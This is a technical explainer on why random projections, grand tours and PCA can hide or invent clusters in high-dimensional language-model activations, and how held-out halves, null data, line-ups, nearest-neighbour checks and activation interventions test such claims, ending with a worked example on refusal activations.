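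Two equal Gaussian clusters don't form two separate peaks until their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart. Here that requires $s$ to exceed 0.2, so the line between the centres must be within about 78 degrees of the plane of the view. The typical angle in 4,096 dimensions is about 88.7 degrees, and the chance of a random view within 78 degrees is about $10^{-36}$. If a viewer watched 60 unrelated random views per second for a year, the best of these nearly two billion views would show the centres about 1 standard deviation apart, still with a single peak. The frames of a real tour are less varied, since each one closely resembles the one before.

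UMAP and t-SNE may do much better on the same data because they use distances in the full space. Points in the same group are only slightly closer together than points in different groups, but this difference is enough that roughly nine in ten of a point's 15 nearest neighbours come from its own group. A layout with two clusters would therefore be correct. A researcher who brushed one cluster and watched a grand tour would see the highlighted points spread evenly through the rest in frame after frame, and would wrongly conclude that the gap between the clusters was false.

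A long tour that never shows a gap is decent evidence against one when the data has four or five dimensions, but practically no evidence when it has 4,096, because the tour would then look the same with or without the gap.

Random views do show groups as separate if they are far enough apart. The centres would have to be 181 units apart in the full space to appear 4 standard deviations apart in a typical view. That is twice the typical distance between two points of the same group.

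Real activations also vary more in some directions than in others, which makes random views somewhat better than this example suggests. On average, a direction's share of the variance in a random view is about equal to its share of the total variance. In the Wikipedia paragraphs that de Bodt and colleagues analysed, the first two principal components held 6.6% of the variance, about 25 times what two directions would hold if all 768 were equal. Still, only about 6.6% of the variance in a random view of these paragraphs would come from those two components, and the rest would come from the other 766.

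### Why most views look Gaussian

The example assumed Gaussian noise, but random views tend to look Gaussian even when the data are not. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. Meckes (2009), in *Approximation of Projections of Random Vectors*, restates their theorem for projections onto a single direction. The data are $n$ fixed points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in $p$ dimensions, and both $n$ and $p$ grow without limit. There are two conditions, which must hold for some $\sigma^2 > 0$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$:

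- The share of points with $\big|\lVert x_j\rVert^2 - \sigma^2 p\big| > \varepsilon p$ tends to zero, so nearly all points are about equally far from the origin.
- The share of pairs with $|x_j^{\mathsf T}x_k| > \varepsilon p$ tends to zero, so nearly all pairs of points are almost perpendicular as seen from the origin.

If both hold, the histogram of the points along a random direction approaches a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$.

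The proof in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) shows that the bell curve comes from the random choice of view. A random direction is nearly the same as a list of $p$ independent Gaussian numbers divided by $\sqrt p$. The position of a point $x_j$ along it is a weighted sum of these numbers, so it is also Gaussian, with variance $\lVert x_j\rVert^2/p$. The positions of two points have covariance $x_j^{\mathsf T}x_k/p$, which is close to zero if the points are almost perpendicular. The dots then behave like independent draws from one Gaussian, whatever the shape of the original data.

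Dümbgen and Zerial also show that the conditions are necessary, once the first is relaxed to let points lie at different distances from the origin. The views then look like several round Gaussian clouds of different widths, overlaid on the same centre. They may have a dense middle and a thin halo, but no separate clusters. *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings* (Duembgen, 2024) describes this effect as a well-known problem in looking for structure through linear projections.

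The two groups from the example nearly meet both conditions. With the origin halfway between the centres, the squared lengths are about 4,121 and vary by about 90. The product $x_j^{\mathsf T}x_k$ is typically around 64 from noise alone, and the separation adds or subtracts 25. Both are small compared with 4,096.

Dümbgen and Zerial show that, for a cloud whose coordinates vary independently, the conditions fail if the mean's squared distance from the origin remains a fixed share of $p$ as the number of coordinates grows. They also fail if a single coordinate keeps a fixed share of the total variance. Activations with a few very strong directions could fall into the second case, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that every layer of every model looks Gaussian in a random view.

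It also gives little indication of how large $p$ has to be. Meckes extends the result to views of two or more dimensions and gives an explicit bound on their average departure from a Gaussian. For two-dimensional views, the main term of this bound is inversely proportional to the eleventh root of $p$. If nothing else changes, going from 10 dimensions to 4,096 reduces it by only about 42%. The true departure may be much smaller than the bound, but for a particular layer it is safer to look at the data or do a direct calculation, as with the two groups above.

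Dümbgen and Zerial warn against concluding that data are Gaussian because several projections look Gaussian. They also show that a random view of a sample usually resembles the same view of the population. The typical difference is at most on the order of $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.02 for 5,000 points, regardless of the dimension $p$. Their bound for the worst view is on the order of $\sqrt{p/n}$, which is 0.9 for 5,000 points in 4,096 dimensions. A random view is therefore unlikely to show a chance pattern, but a view picked for its striking pattern may well show one.

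### Piling and how to spread the points out

Random views have another problem, which is that most of the dots crowd together near the centre. Laa, Cook and Lee (2020), in *Burning sage*, explain this piling with points spread evenly through a ball of radius $R$. The share of dots within a distance $r$ of the centre of the screen is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{p/2}.$$

The share of dots within half the ball's radius of the plot's centre ($r = R/2$) is 35% in three dimensions, 76% in ten and practically 100% in a hundred. In 4,096 dimensions, half the dots lie within 1.8% of the radius from the centre, forming a spot 18 pixels across if the whole ball fills a plot 1,000 pixels wide. Yet hardly any points are near the centre in the full space. In ten dimensions, only one in a thousand lies within half the radius. The points look central on the plot because most of their distance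 from the centre is perpendicular to the screen.

Laa and colleagues correct this by moving each dot outwards after the projection, from the distance $r$ to

$$r' = R\sqrt{1 - \left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{p/2}}.$$

This spreads the points of an evenly filled ball evenly over the disc. It multiplies small distances from the centre by about $\sqrt{p/2}$, which is 2.2 for ten dimensions and 45 for 4,096, and compresses the outer parts. In ten dimensions, everything beyond half the radius ends up in the outermost eighth of the radius. The user can strengthen the effect by choosing a smaller $R$ or by multiplying $p$ by a factor $\gamma$.

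The four examples in the paper have only five or six dimensions. The word "EUREKA", hidden in the pollen data, was not visible with the default settings but appeared with $R = 1$ or $\gamma = 20$. The rescaling made a tour of five principal components of drawings of bananas, cacti and crabs easier to read, and the bananas turned out to form two subgroups. In a similar tour of mouse retina cells, it made it easier to see one cluster separate from two others. Those two stayed mixed in most frames, and Laa and colleagues suggest that they may be a single cluster, though they could still differ in the components that the tour left out.

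The rescaling can't restore information the projection removed. It uses only each point's position on the screen, so two points that land in the same place stay together however far apart they are in the full space. For the two groups in 4,096 dimensions, it would turn a small round cloud into a large one, and the best dividing line would still put 46% of the points on the wrong side.

Rescaling can also make distances on the screen longer than they are in the data, which an ordinary projection never does. A gap in a rescaled view is still a gap in the ordinary projection, but the viewer has to undo the rescaling formula to find its width. Laa and colleagues acknowledge the distortion and argue that it is easier to interpret than t-SNE's because a simple function controls it.

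### What noise does to the overlay

The mesh that Gamage and colleagues draw inside the data doesn't solve the problem, even though its residuals use all $p$ dimensions. Distances in high-dimensional noise are nearly equal, an effect known as distance concentration. In the example, two points of the same group are typically 90.5 units apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1. Laa and colleagues note that in the extreme case of very many dimensions and few points, the points lie at the corners of a simplex, a shape whose corners can all be equally far from one another.

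Suppose a layout of the 5,000 points fills 500 hexagons, with ten points in each. A good layout never puts points from different groups in the same hexagon, and a bad one fills every hexagon with five points from each group. Neither takes the noise into account when it arranges the points. The noise then adds about

$$p\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right) = 0.9\,p$$

to the squared RMSE, where $m/n$ is the number of occupied hexagons per point. In the bad layout, every lifted centre lies about halfway between the groups, 5 units from the centre of each, which adds another 25. The result depends heavily on $p$:

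| Dimensions $p$ | RMSE of the good layout | RMSE of the bad layout | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.90 | 5.35 | 182% |
| 10 | 3.00 | 5.83 | 94% |
| 50 | 6.71 | 8.37 | 25% |
| 4,096 | 60.72 | 60.92 | 0.3% |

In 4,096 dimensions, the worst mistake a layout could make with these groups raises the error by a third of a percent. If the bad layout filled 31 more hexagons than the good one, it would get the better score. Even with equal numbers of hexagons, a bad layout could make up the difference by grouping points whose noise happens to be slightly more similar. The difference is larger than chance would produce with random groupings, but real layouts don't group points at random, and 0.3% is too small to notice on a plot of RMSE curves.

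Individual residuals are no better. If a single point ends up in a hexagon with nine points from the other group, its squared residual rises by 81. That increase would stand out in four dimensions, where ordinary squared residuals are around 3.6, but not in 4,096 dimensions, where they are around 3,686 and already vary by about 81.

Long links in the mesh also become hard to recognise. Each lifted centre is an average of ten points, so some noise remains in every coordinate. In 4,096 dimensions, this noise alone puts two centres from the same group about 28.6 units apart. Two centres from different groups are about 30.3 units apart, only 6% further. In four dimensions, a link between the groups would be eleven times as long as one within a group. In a random view, the mesh would look like a tangle in the middle of the cloud whether the layout was good or bad.

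Gamage and colleagues tested their method in four to ten dimensions, where mistakes of this size are obvious. Their results don't show that the method would work on a language model's raw activations.

### Faster drawing does not show more directions

On a MacBook with an M1 Max chip, the tour software *dtour* draws at least 60 frames per second for up to 5 million points, 40 for 10 million and 25 for 20 million. With thousands of dimensions, memory may run out before drawing speed becomes a problem. At four bytes per number, five million vectors of 4,096 numbers take up 82 gigabytes. But 5,000 such vectors need only 82 megabytes, so an ordinary computer could easily run the tour in the example.

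Plotting more points makes a view denser, and showing more frames per second makes the movement smoother, but neither changes the angle between the view and the direction that separates the groups. Doubling the number of random views hardly helps either, because the chance of a good view falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, $p$. Steering by hand also has limits, and one student found axis handles unusable in 64 dimensions.

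A planned route could make sure that no direction is left out completely. In 4,096 dimensions, this would take 2,048 planes at right angles to one another, or about an hour and 42 minutes at three seconds per plane. But the squared lengths of a unit vector's projections onto these planes always add up to one. If the line between the centres of the two groups is spread evenly over all the planes, each plane shows the centres 0.22 standard deviations apart, the same as a typical random view.

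## Reducing dimensions first, steering the tour and testing on new data

A tour works better when it doesn't have to cover all 4,096 dimensions. Most analysts run PCA first and tour only the first few principal components. They can also steer the tour towards views that show structure. Either method can find a gap that random views would miss, but PCA can discard the group being checked, and a steered tour can find apparent groups in pure noise.

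### Touring only the strongest components

PCA works very well on the earlier example of two large groups, with 5,000 vectors and centres 10 standard deviations apart. The separation adds 25 to the variance along the line between the centres, while every other direction has a variance of 1, so the first component points within about 10 degrees of that line. In a tour of the first ten components, about one random view in 16 keeps at least 71% of the distance between the centres, so a clear gap appears within seconds.

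A small group fares much worse. Suppose ten of 10,000 vectors, or 0.1%, lie 10 standard deviations from the rest. By the formula $f(1-f)D^2$ from the mouse brain example, they add only $0.001 \times 0.999 \times 10^2 \approx 0.1$ to the variance along their direction. Under equal noise, PCA begins to detect a direction only when its extra variance exceeds about

$$\sqrt{p/n} = \sqrt{4096/10000} = 0.64.$$

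*Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) derives the same scaling for how strong a signal must be before PCA can find it. The threshold exists because a sample's variances differ between directions even when the true variances are all equal. With these numbers, the first principal component of pure noise has a sample variance of about 2.7, although the true variance is 1. PCA therefore can't distinguish the small group's direction, which has a variance of 1.1, from thousands of noise components.

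To pass the threshold, the group would need about 65 members instead of ten, or a distance of 25 standard deviations instead of 10. If its share and distance stayed the same, the sample would need about 410,000 vectors. Collecting more inputs of the rare kind is usually easier. If they make up 5% of the sample, they add 4.75 to the variance, and PCA finds them easily. But the sample then no longer shows how common such inputs are.

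In this example UMAP would miss the small group too, because each member has thousands of outside points closer to it than a typical fellow member. But UMAP can find a group that PCA discards if the noise has fewer dimensions. Suppose the activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 in 30 directions and hardly at all in the others, and ten points lie 10 units away along a 31st direction. Two members are typically 7.7 units apart, while a member and an outsider are typically 12.6 units apart, so each member's nine nearest neighbours are the other nine members. But the direction that separates the group ranks 31st by variance, so a tour of the first 30 components would show no gap, and a researcher might wrongly dismiss a correct UMAP cluster.

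The tour should therefore cover at least the components used to make the layout. Hoyt and Owen, for example, used PCA to reduce each layer to 50 components before running t-SNE. Touring the same 50 would check what t-SNE did to them, but not what PCA removed. The same limit applies to the tour of mouse brain cells in *dtour*. Checking the whole procedure requires the original activations.

### A few very large activations

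In many language models, a few very large values, called "massive activations", determine the first component. They occur in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of a text, and help direct the model's attention. Suppose one vector in 100 has a value of 3,000 in a coordinate where the others are near zero, and the remaining variance is 1 in each of 4,096 directions. By the formula above, that coordinate has a variance of about 89,000, or 96% of the total. On a plot 1,000 pixels wide that spans this range, a gap of 10 units between two groups of ordinary tokens would be about three pixels wide.

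Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first component held between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen. The share also varied by layer in Pythia-1.4B, from 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 to 11% at the last layer.

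This problem is worse in some models than in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. It took only one or two components to explain 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with huge values there, but hundreds in models without them. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found a moderate concentration on average, with 9% of the variance in the largest coordinate and 19% in the top five. The choice of tokens probably explains some of these differences, as the Llama result suggests. A researcher can check a particular layer by looking at its component variances before starting the tour.

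Keeping a high share of the variance also doesn't guarantee that the tour includes the structure of interest. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) recorded activations for the same sentences in ten languages. In some layers of BLOOM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, two components held 98% of the variance. A linear classifier using only these components identified the language no better than chance, but one using only the remaining directions was right 96–99% of the time. A UMAP plot of the full activations could correctly show clusters by language, while a tour of those two components would show the languages mixed together.

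The simplest fix is to remove the first component, or the first few, and run PCA on what remains. Another is to clip extreme values, as *Latent Performance Profiling* did in a robustness check that limited the five most variable coordinates to within three standard deviations of their means. A third is to rescale all coordinates to equal variance, a method that *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) credits to Timkey and van Schijndel. Rescaling enlarges coordinates that are mostly noise, and it changes which points are neighbours.

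Large coordinates can be useful to the model. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied coordinates of the last layer that have extreme values for most inputs, and found that they help models predict frequent words. Removing very few of them significantly affected performance. A map without the largest directions may be much easier to read, but it shows only part of what the model uses. If a cluster appears only with or only without those directions, the researcher should report both maps.

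### Steering the tour towards structure

A guided tour finds high-scoring views by changing the current view slightly and keeping changes that raise the score. Statisticians call this projection pursuit. It can find a view that a random tour would practically never reach, but the search becomes harder as dimensions are added. *Using tours to visually investigate properties of new projection pursuit indexes* (2019) describes the search space as growing exponentially and cites a study that reduced 56 dimensions to six components before searching.

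With enough dimensions, the search will find structure even in noise. *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) studies Gaussian noise as the number of dimensions $p$ and the number of samples $n$ both grow. If $p/n$ grows without limit, one can find a projection that approximates any chosen distribution. If $p/n$ approaches a positive constant, projections can approximate only some distributions, including clearly non-Gaussian ones. If $p/n$ tends to zero, every projection looks Gaussian.

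Zhang, Ye and Wang (2023), in *A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions*, explain how to construct a false view. Choose a position $a_i$ on the screen for each point $x_i$, then solve the equations

$$z^{\mathsf T}x_i = a_i$$

for the direction $z$. With fewer points than dimensions, a solution always exists. The only obstacle is that $z$ may not be longer than 1, which limits how far apart the positions can be. With more points than dimensions, one can still choose the positions of some of them, and the rest form an ordinary bell curve. Their summary of the theorems gives these examples for noise with a standard deviation of 1:

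| Dimensions | Vectors | $p/n$ | A view that the search could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 400 | 10.2 | all points in two tight clumps, 6 units apart |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 4.1 | all points in two tight clumps, 3.5 units apart |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.41 | a bell curve with an extra clump of about 200 points on each side, 2.9 units from the centre |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.001 | close to a plain bell curve |

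The false view can even get a better score than the true one. Grozavescu and Girolami use excess kurtosis, a measure based on fourth powers that is 0 for a Gaussian and reaches its minimum of −2 when the points form two equal, perfectly tight clumps. For two equal groups whose centres are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the true view has the value

$$\kappa = -\frac{\Delta^4}{8(1 + \Delta^2/4)^2},$$

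which is −1.85 for $\Delta = 10$. But with 4,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, some direction of pure noise reaches exactly −2. A search for the lowest value would prefer this direction to a real gap of 10 standard deviations.

Restricting the search to a few directions, as in the last row of the table, largely removes this danger. Grozavescu and Girolami prove that the restriction loses nothing in their setting if the chosen directions contain the whole signal. With neural networks, nobody knows in advance which directions those are, and PCA can miss them. The researcher therefore has to weigh the risk of missing a real group in a narrow search against the risk of finding a spurious one in a wide search.

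### How often random groups separate

Steering by group labels has a similar problem, for which Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives an exact formula. Give each of $n$ points in $p$ dimensions one of two labels by tossing a coin. As long as the points don't line up in some special way, the chance that a plane through the origin separates the labels is

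$$P = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

This is the same as the chance of fewer than $p$ heads in $n-1$ coin tosses. For four points in two dimensions, it is the chance of at most one head in three tosses, which is one half. The chance is one half whenever $n = 2p$.

In 4,096 dimensions, that point comes at 8,192 vectors, and the change around it is abrupt. A plane separates practically every random labelling of 5,000 vectors, because 4,999 coin tosses almost never give as many as 4,096 heads, but it separates practically no random labelling of 10,000. A perfect linear division of 5,000 activation vectors is therefore no evidence that the two groups differ, while a perfect division of 10,000 rules out random labels.

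Unlike random labels, cluster labels from a UMAP plot already contain information about where the points lie, because UMAP positioned the points using the same activations. If you cut a round Gaussian cloud with no groups in half through the middle and colour the halves red and blue, the colours separate perfectly along the direction of the cut. Their centres are 1.6 standard deviations apart, although there is no gap between the halves. A UMAP plot that breaks one continuous group into two pieces produces similar labels. A guided tour that searches for the view that best separates those labels will find one, and the researcher will seem to have confirmed the split.

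This is circular, and more data from the same layout won't help. Hoyt and Owen avoided the problem by steering the tour with the class labels of the images, which existed before they ran t-SNE. For unlabelled activations, a researcher could have people sort the inputs into categories without seeing the layout. Otherwise, the clusters can suggest a direction, but the researcher has to test it on points that were not used to form the clusters.

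### Choosing a view on one half and looking at the other

The researcher should split the inputs into halves A and B before running UMAP. They use half A to make the layout, mark the clusters and choose the view, then fix the projection matrix and apply it to half B without cluster colours. A real gap should reappear as an empty or sparse strip in the same place. If the layout has cut a continuous cloud in two, half B will show a single mass across the boundary. High accuracy in predicting the cluster labels wouldn't be enough to show a gap, since the red and blue halves of the Gaussian cloud are also easy to predict.

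The difference between the halves can be large. Split 5,000 vectors of pure noise at random into two groups, and the group means are about

$$\sqrt{4p/n} = \sqrt{4 \times 4096/5000} \approx 1.8$$

standard deviations apart, purely by chance. A view along the line between these means shows that separation in the same vectors. In new vectors, it has no reason to reappear.

Linear views make this test easy because the same matrix applies to any new point. *Neural networks and deep learning* also uses this property when it draws training and test penguins with different symbols in one guided tour to see whether the two sets match. For activations, the halves must also be independent. Two paraphrases of the same prompt, or two tokens from the same page, belong in the same half, because otherwise half B partly repeats half A.

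Testing on half B can show that a view is false, but it can't find the right one. Grozavescu and Girolami added noise coordinates to data with a real signal, searched one sample for directions that showed structure, and tested those directions on another sample. They showed almost no structure in the new sample, so the test correctly rejected them. With 12,800 test points, the test also ranked the true direction above the one the search had chosen, but this didn't help because the search had never found the true direction. If a view fails on half B, that is evidence against the view, but only weak evidence that no other view has a gap.

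### Null data and line-ups

A researcher also needs to know how impressive the best view would be if there were no groups. Null data provide the comparison. One can generate them by drawing Gaussian vectors with the mean $\bar x$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the real activations,

$$x^{*} = \bar x + \Sigma^{1/2} z,$$

where $z$ is a list of $p$ independent standard normal numbers. The null cloud is then as stretched as the real one, in the same directions, but it has no gaps. Matching the covariance matters because a round null cloud would look different from almost any layer, whether or not the layer contains groups. Massive activations need attention first, since a Gaussian with the same enormous variance spreads out smoothly and doesn't imitate a few remote points.

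The null data have to go through every step applied to the real data, including PCA, UMAP, marking clusters and steering the tour. Comparing the best of a million real views with a single random view of noise would be unfair. Repeated UMAP runs on the real data don't replace the comparison with null data, because the same false pattern can appear every time, as *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* shows with a Gaussian cloud.

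A researcher can judge the result by eye with a line-up, hiding the real plot among 19 null plots and asking someone who hasn't seen it to pick the one that looks different. If the real data have no more structure than the null data, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. With five viewers and a fresh set of null plots for each, the chance that at least three pick it is about 0.1%. Success shows only that the real data differ visibly from the null data. The reason might be a curved shape or a few outliers, so the viewers should also describe what they noticed.

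### Neighbours and gaps in the full space

Some questions can be answered without a plot, such as whether members of a group are close together. To test this, one can take each new vector, find its 15 nearest neighbours in the original activations and count how many share its label. The labels should again come from people or from known properties of the inputs. If three groups of equal size are thoroughly mixed, about a third of the neighbours will match.

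Holmström and colleagues provide evidence that such tests can find what a few components miss. They compared several measures of how much languages share a model's activation space, including one based on the five nearest neighbours in the full space and one based on the components with 98% of the variance. Across 21 models, the neighbour measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well skills learned in English transferred to other languages, against 0.52 for the component measure. They concede that transfer may itself depend on local mixing of languages, which would favour the neighbour measure. Still, the component measure gave XGLM-4.5B nearly the same score as OPT-6.7B, a mostly English model, although XGLM was much better at transfer.

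A few huge coordinates can dominate full-space distances, as they can with PCA, so it makes sense to repeat the test after clipping or rescaling. Nearest neighbours also don't measure gaps. To check a gap, the researcher can take the strip found in half A and count the vectors from half B that fall inside it. If none of 10,000 independent vectors do, then with 95% confidence, less than 0.03% of inputs of this kind produce vectors in the strip.

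### Sparse autoencoder directions as axes

Another way to reduce dimensions is to pick a few relevant features of a sparse autoencoder, say six, and tour the space that their decoder vectors span. This may recover a rare group that PCA drops, because an autoencoder can learn a feature for something that occurs in few inputs. The decoder vectors are generally not perpendicular, so the software has to orthogonalize them first, and an axis then no longer corresponds exactly to one feature.

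Projecting the original activations onto these directions is safer than touring the feature values. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders keep at most 64 positive feature values per token and set all others to zero. This can create a gap between points with a feature value of zero and points with a positive one, even if the activations vary continuously. A tour of the feature values would show this false gap, but a tour of the activations can't.

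The directions may also change when the autoencoder is retrained. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as reproduced if another training run had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features were not reproduced, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The first component was again the cause, because each run built it from different features. When they removed it before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Leaving out features that pointed partly along the first component helped nearly as much and required no retraining.

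Even a cosine of 0.7 is a loose match, since a direction keeps only 49% of its squared length when projected onto the other one. The autoencoders left 12–33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, so the features may not cover the group at all. Picking features is also a search, since a dictionary of 16,384 features, the size that Delisle and Tan used for a 4,096-dimensional layer, has 134 million pairs. A striking view found by browsing those pairs needs the same test on half B as one found by a guided tour.

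### Changing the activations

None of these tests shows that the model uses the difference between two groups. To find out, a researcher can change the activations while the model is running. With group means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the change

$$x' = x + (\mu_2 - \mu_1)$$

moves a vector from the first group by the full distance between the means. The model then continues from the changed vector, and the researcher compares its output with the original.

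The comparison needs controls, because a large enough push in almost any direction can disturb a model. Delisle and Tan, for example, tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by copying in feature values from a sentence with a different subject. As a control, they copied values from a sentence in which only another noun had changed. An attempt counted as successful only if the subject edit switched the verb and the control edit didn't. With the original ranking of features, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Leaving out the features tied to the first component raised it to only 9%, 32% and 4%. In Gemma-2-2B it was about 65% either way.

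Damage from removing a direction is even harder to interpret. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the first component, and this caused 88–100% of the damage that removing the whole feature did. They attribute this to several features that normally cancel one another outside that component. Removing one leaves a new error, and the model gets worse because of that error rather than because it has lost the concept in the feature's label.

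A gap is evidence that activations form separate groups, while an intervention tests whether the model uses a direction. A model might use a direction as a continuous scale, with activations spread evenly along it and no groups. It might also have two clearly separate groups without using the difference between them, as could happen with two kinds of bag in Hoyt and Owen's network. A claim that a model has distinct groups and uses them therefore needs both kinds of evidence.

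### A worked example: three groups of refusals

Suppose a researcher takes 20,000 prompts that a chat model refused and, for each one, saves the 4,096 activations of one layer at the last token before the answer. A UMAP plot of half of the prompts shows three clusters with wide gaps. One cluster contains mostly dangerous requests, another mostly requests for private information about people, and the third mostly requests for medical advice. The researcher claims that this layer contains three separate groups of refusals and that the model uses the differences between them.

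Before making the plot, the researcher has split 20,000 prompts into two equal halves, A and B, keeping all versions of the same prompt in one half. The researcher can first check where the prompts came from. If all the medical prompts come from one dataset and begin with the same sentence, the cluster may reflect that sentence. Rewording a few hundred of them would test this. If the reworded prompts land among the other refusals, the medical group was an artefact of the wording.

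The researcher next checks the component variances. If one component holds 95% of the variance, the researcher removes it and runs UMAP again. If the three clusters then merge, a few huge coordinates caused the gaps. There might still be a real difference in those coordinates, but the claim about three kinds of refusal would lose most of its support.

The researcher then generates 19 null datasets from half A and makes a UMAP plot of each. If several of these plots also show three clusters with wide gaps, the original plot is not evidence of groups. If none do, the real activations differ from a stretched Gaussian cloud, but this comparison doesn't show how.

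The researcher then runs the tour on the components that went into UMAP. A clear gap in any view shows that the groups are separate in half A. If no gap appears, the researcher shouldn't reject the claim yet, because the tour may have missed the right view. Three group means always lie in a single plane, so one view contains all the differences between them. The researcher calculates this view from half A and projects half B onto it, in a single colour.

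If the groups are equally large and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, means that are truly 4 apart should appear about 4.3 apart in half A and 3.7 apart in half B. Under the same assumptions, random labels would give centres about 1.6 apart in half A and almost on top of one another in half B. So if half B forms one round mass, the separation in half A was probably due to chance. If it forms two masses, the claim should be limited to two groups. A line-up can settle doubtful cases, provided each null dataset is clustered separately and projected onto the plane through its own cluster means.

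Groups can have the same mean and still be separate, as with a ball inside a shell, so the researcher also checks nearest neighbours. People who haven't seen the plot sort the prompts in both halves into dangerous, private and medical requests. For each vector in half B, the researcher finds the 15 nearest vectors in half A. If only about a third of these have the same category as the vector in half B, there is no sign of three groups in the full space. If half B also forms a single mass, the two results together would be strong evidence against the claim. A share of 90% would show that the categories occupy different regions, but those regions could still touch.

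The most direct way to test the gaps is to write prompts that belong between the groups. For example, a request for a named person's medical records involves both privacy and medicine, and a question about lethal doses is both medical and dangerous. If a few hundred such prompts fill the gaps, the layer has a continuous range of refusals, and the white space in the UMAP plot came from the choice of prompts. If they fall into the existing groups and leave the gaps empty, the claim that the groups are separate becomes much stronger.

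Finally, the researcher shifts the activations of dangerous requests by the private mean minus the dangerous mean. If the model uses this difference, it should still refuse but give privacy as the reason. The researcher also tries random shifts of the same length, and applies the original shift to harmless questions. If the reason for refusing stays the same, or random shifts change it just as often, there is no evidence that the model uses the difference, even if the groups are real. If the original shift also makes the model talk about privacy in response to harmless questions, the direction may represent the topic of privacy in general and have little to do with refusing.
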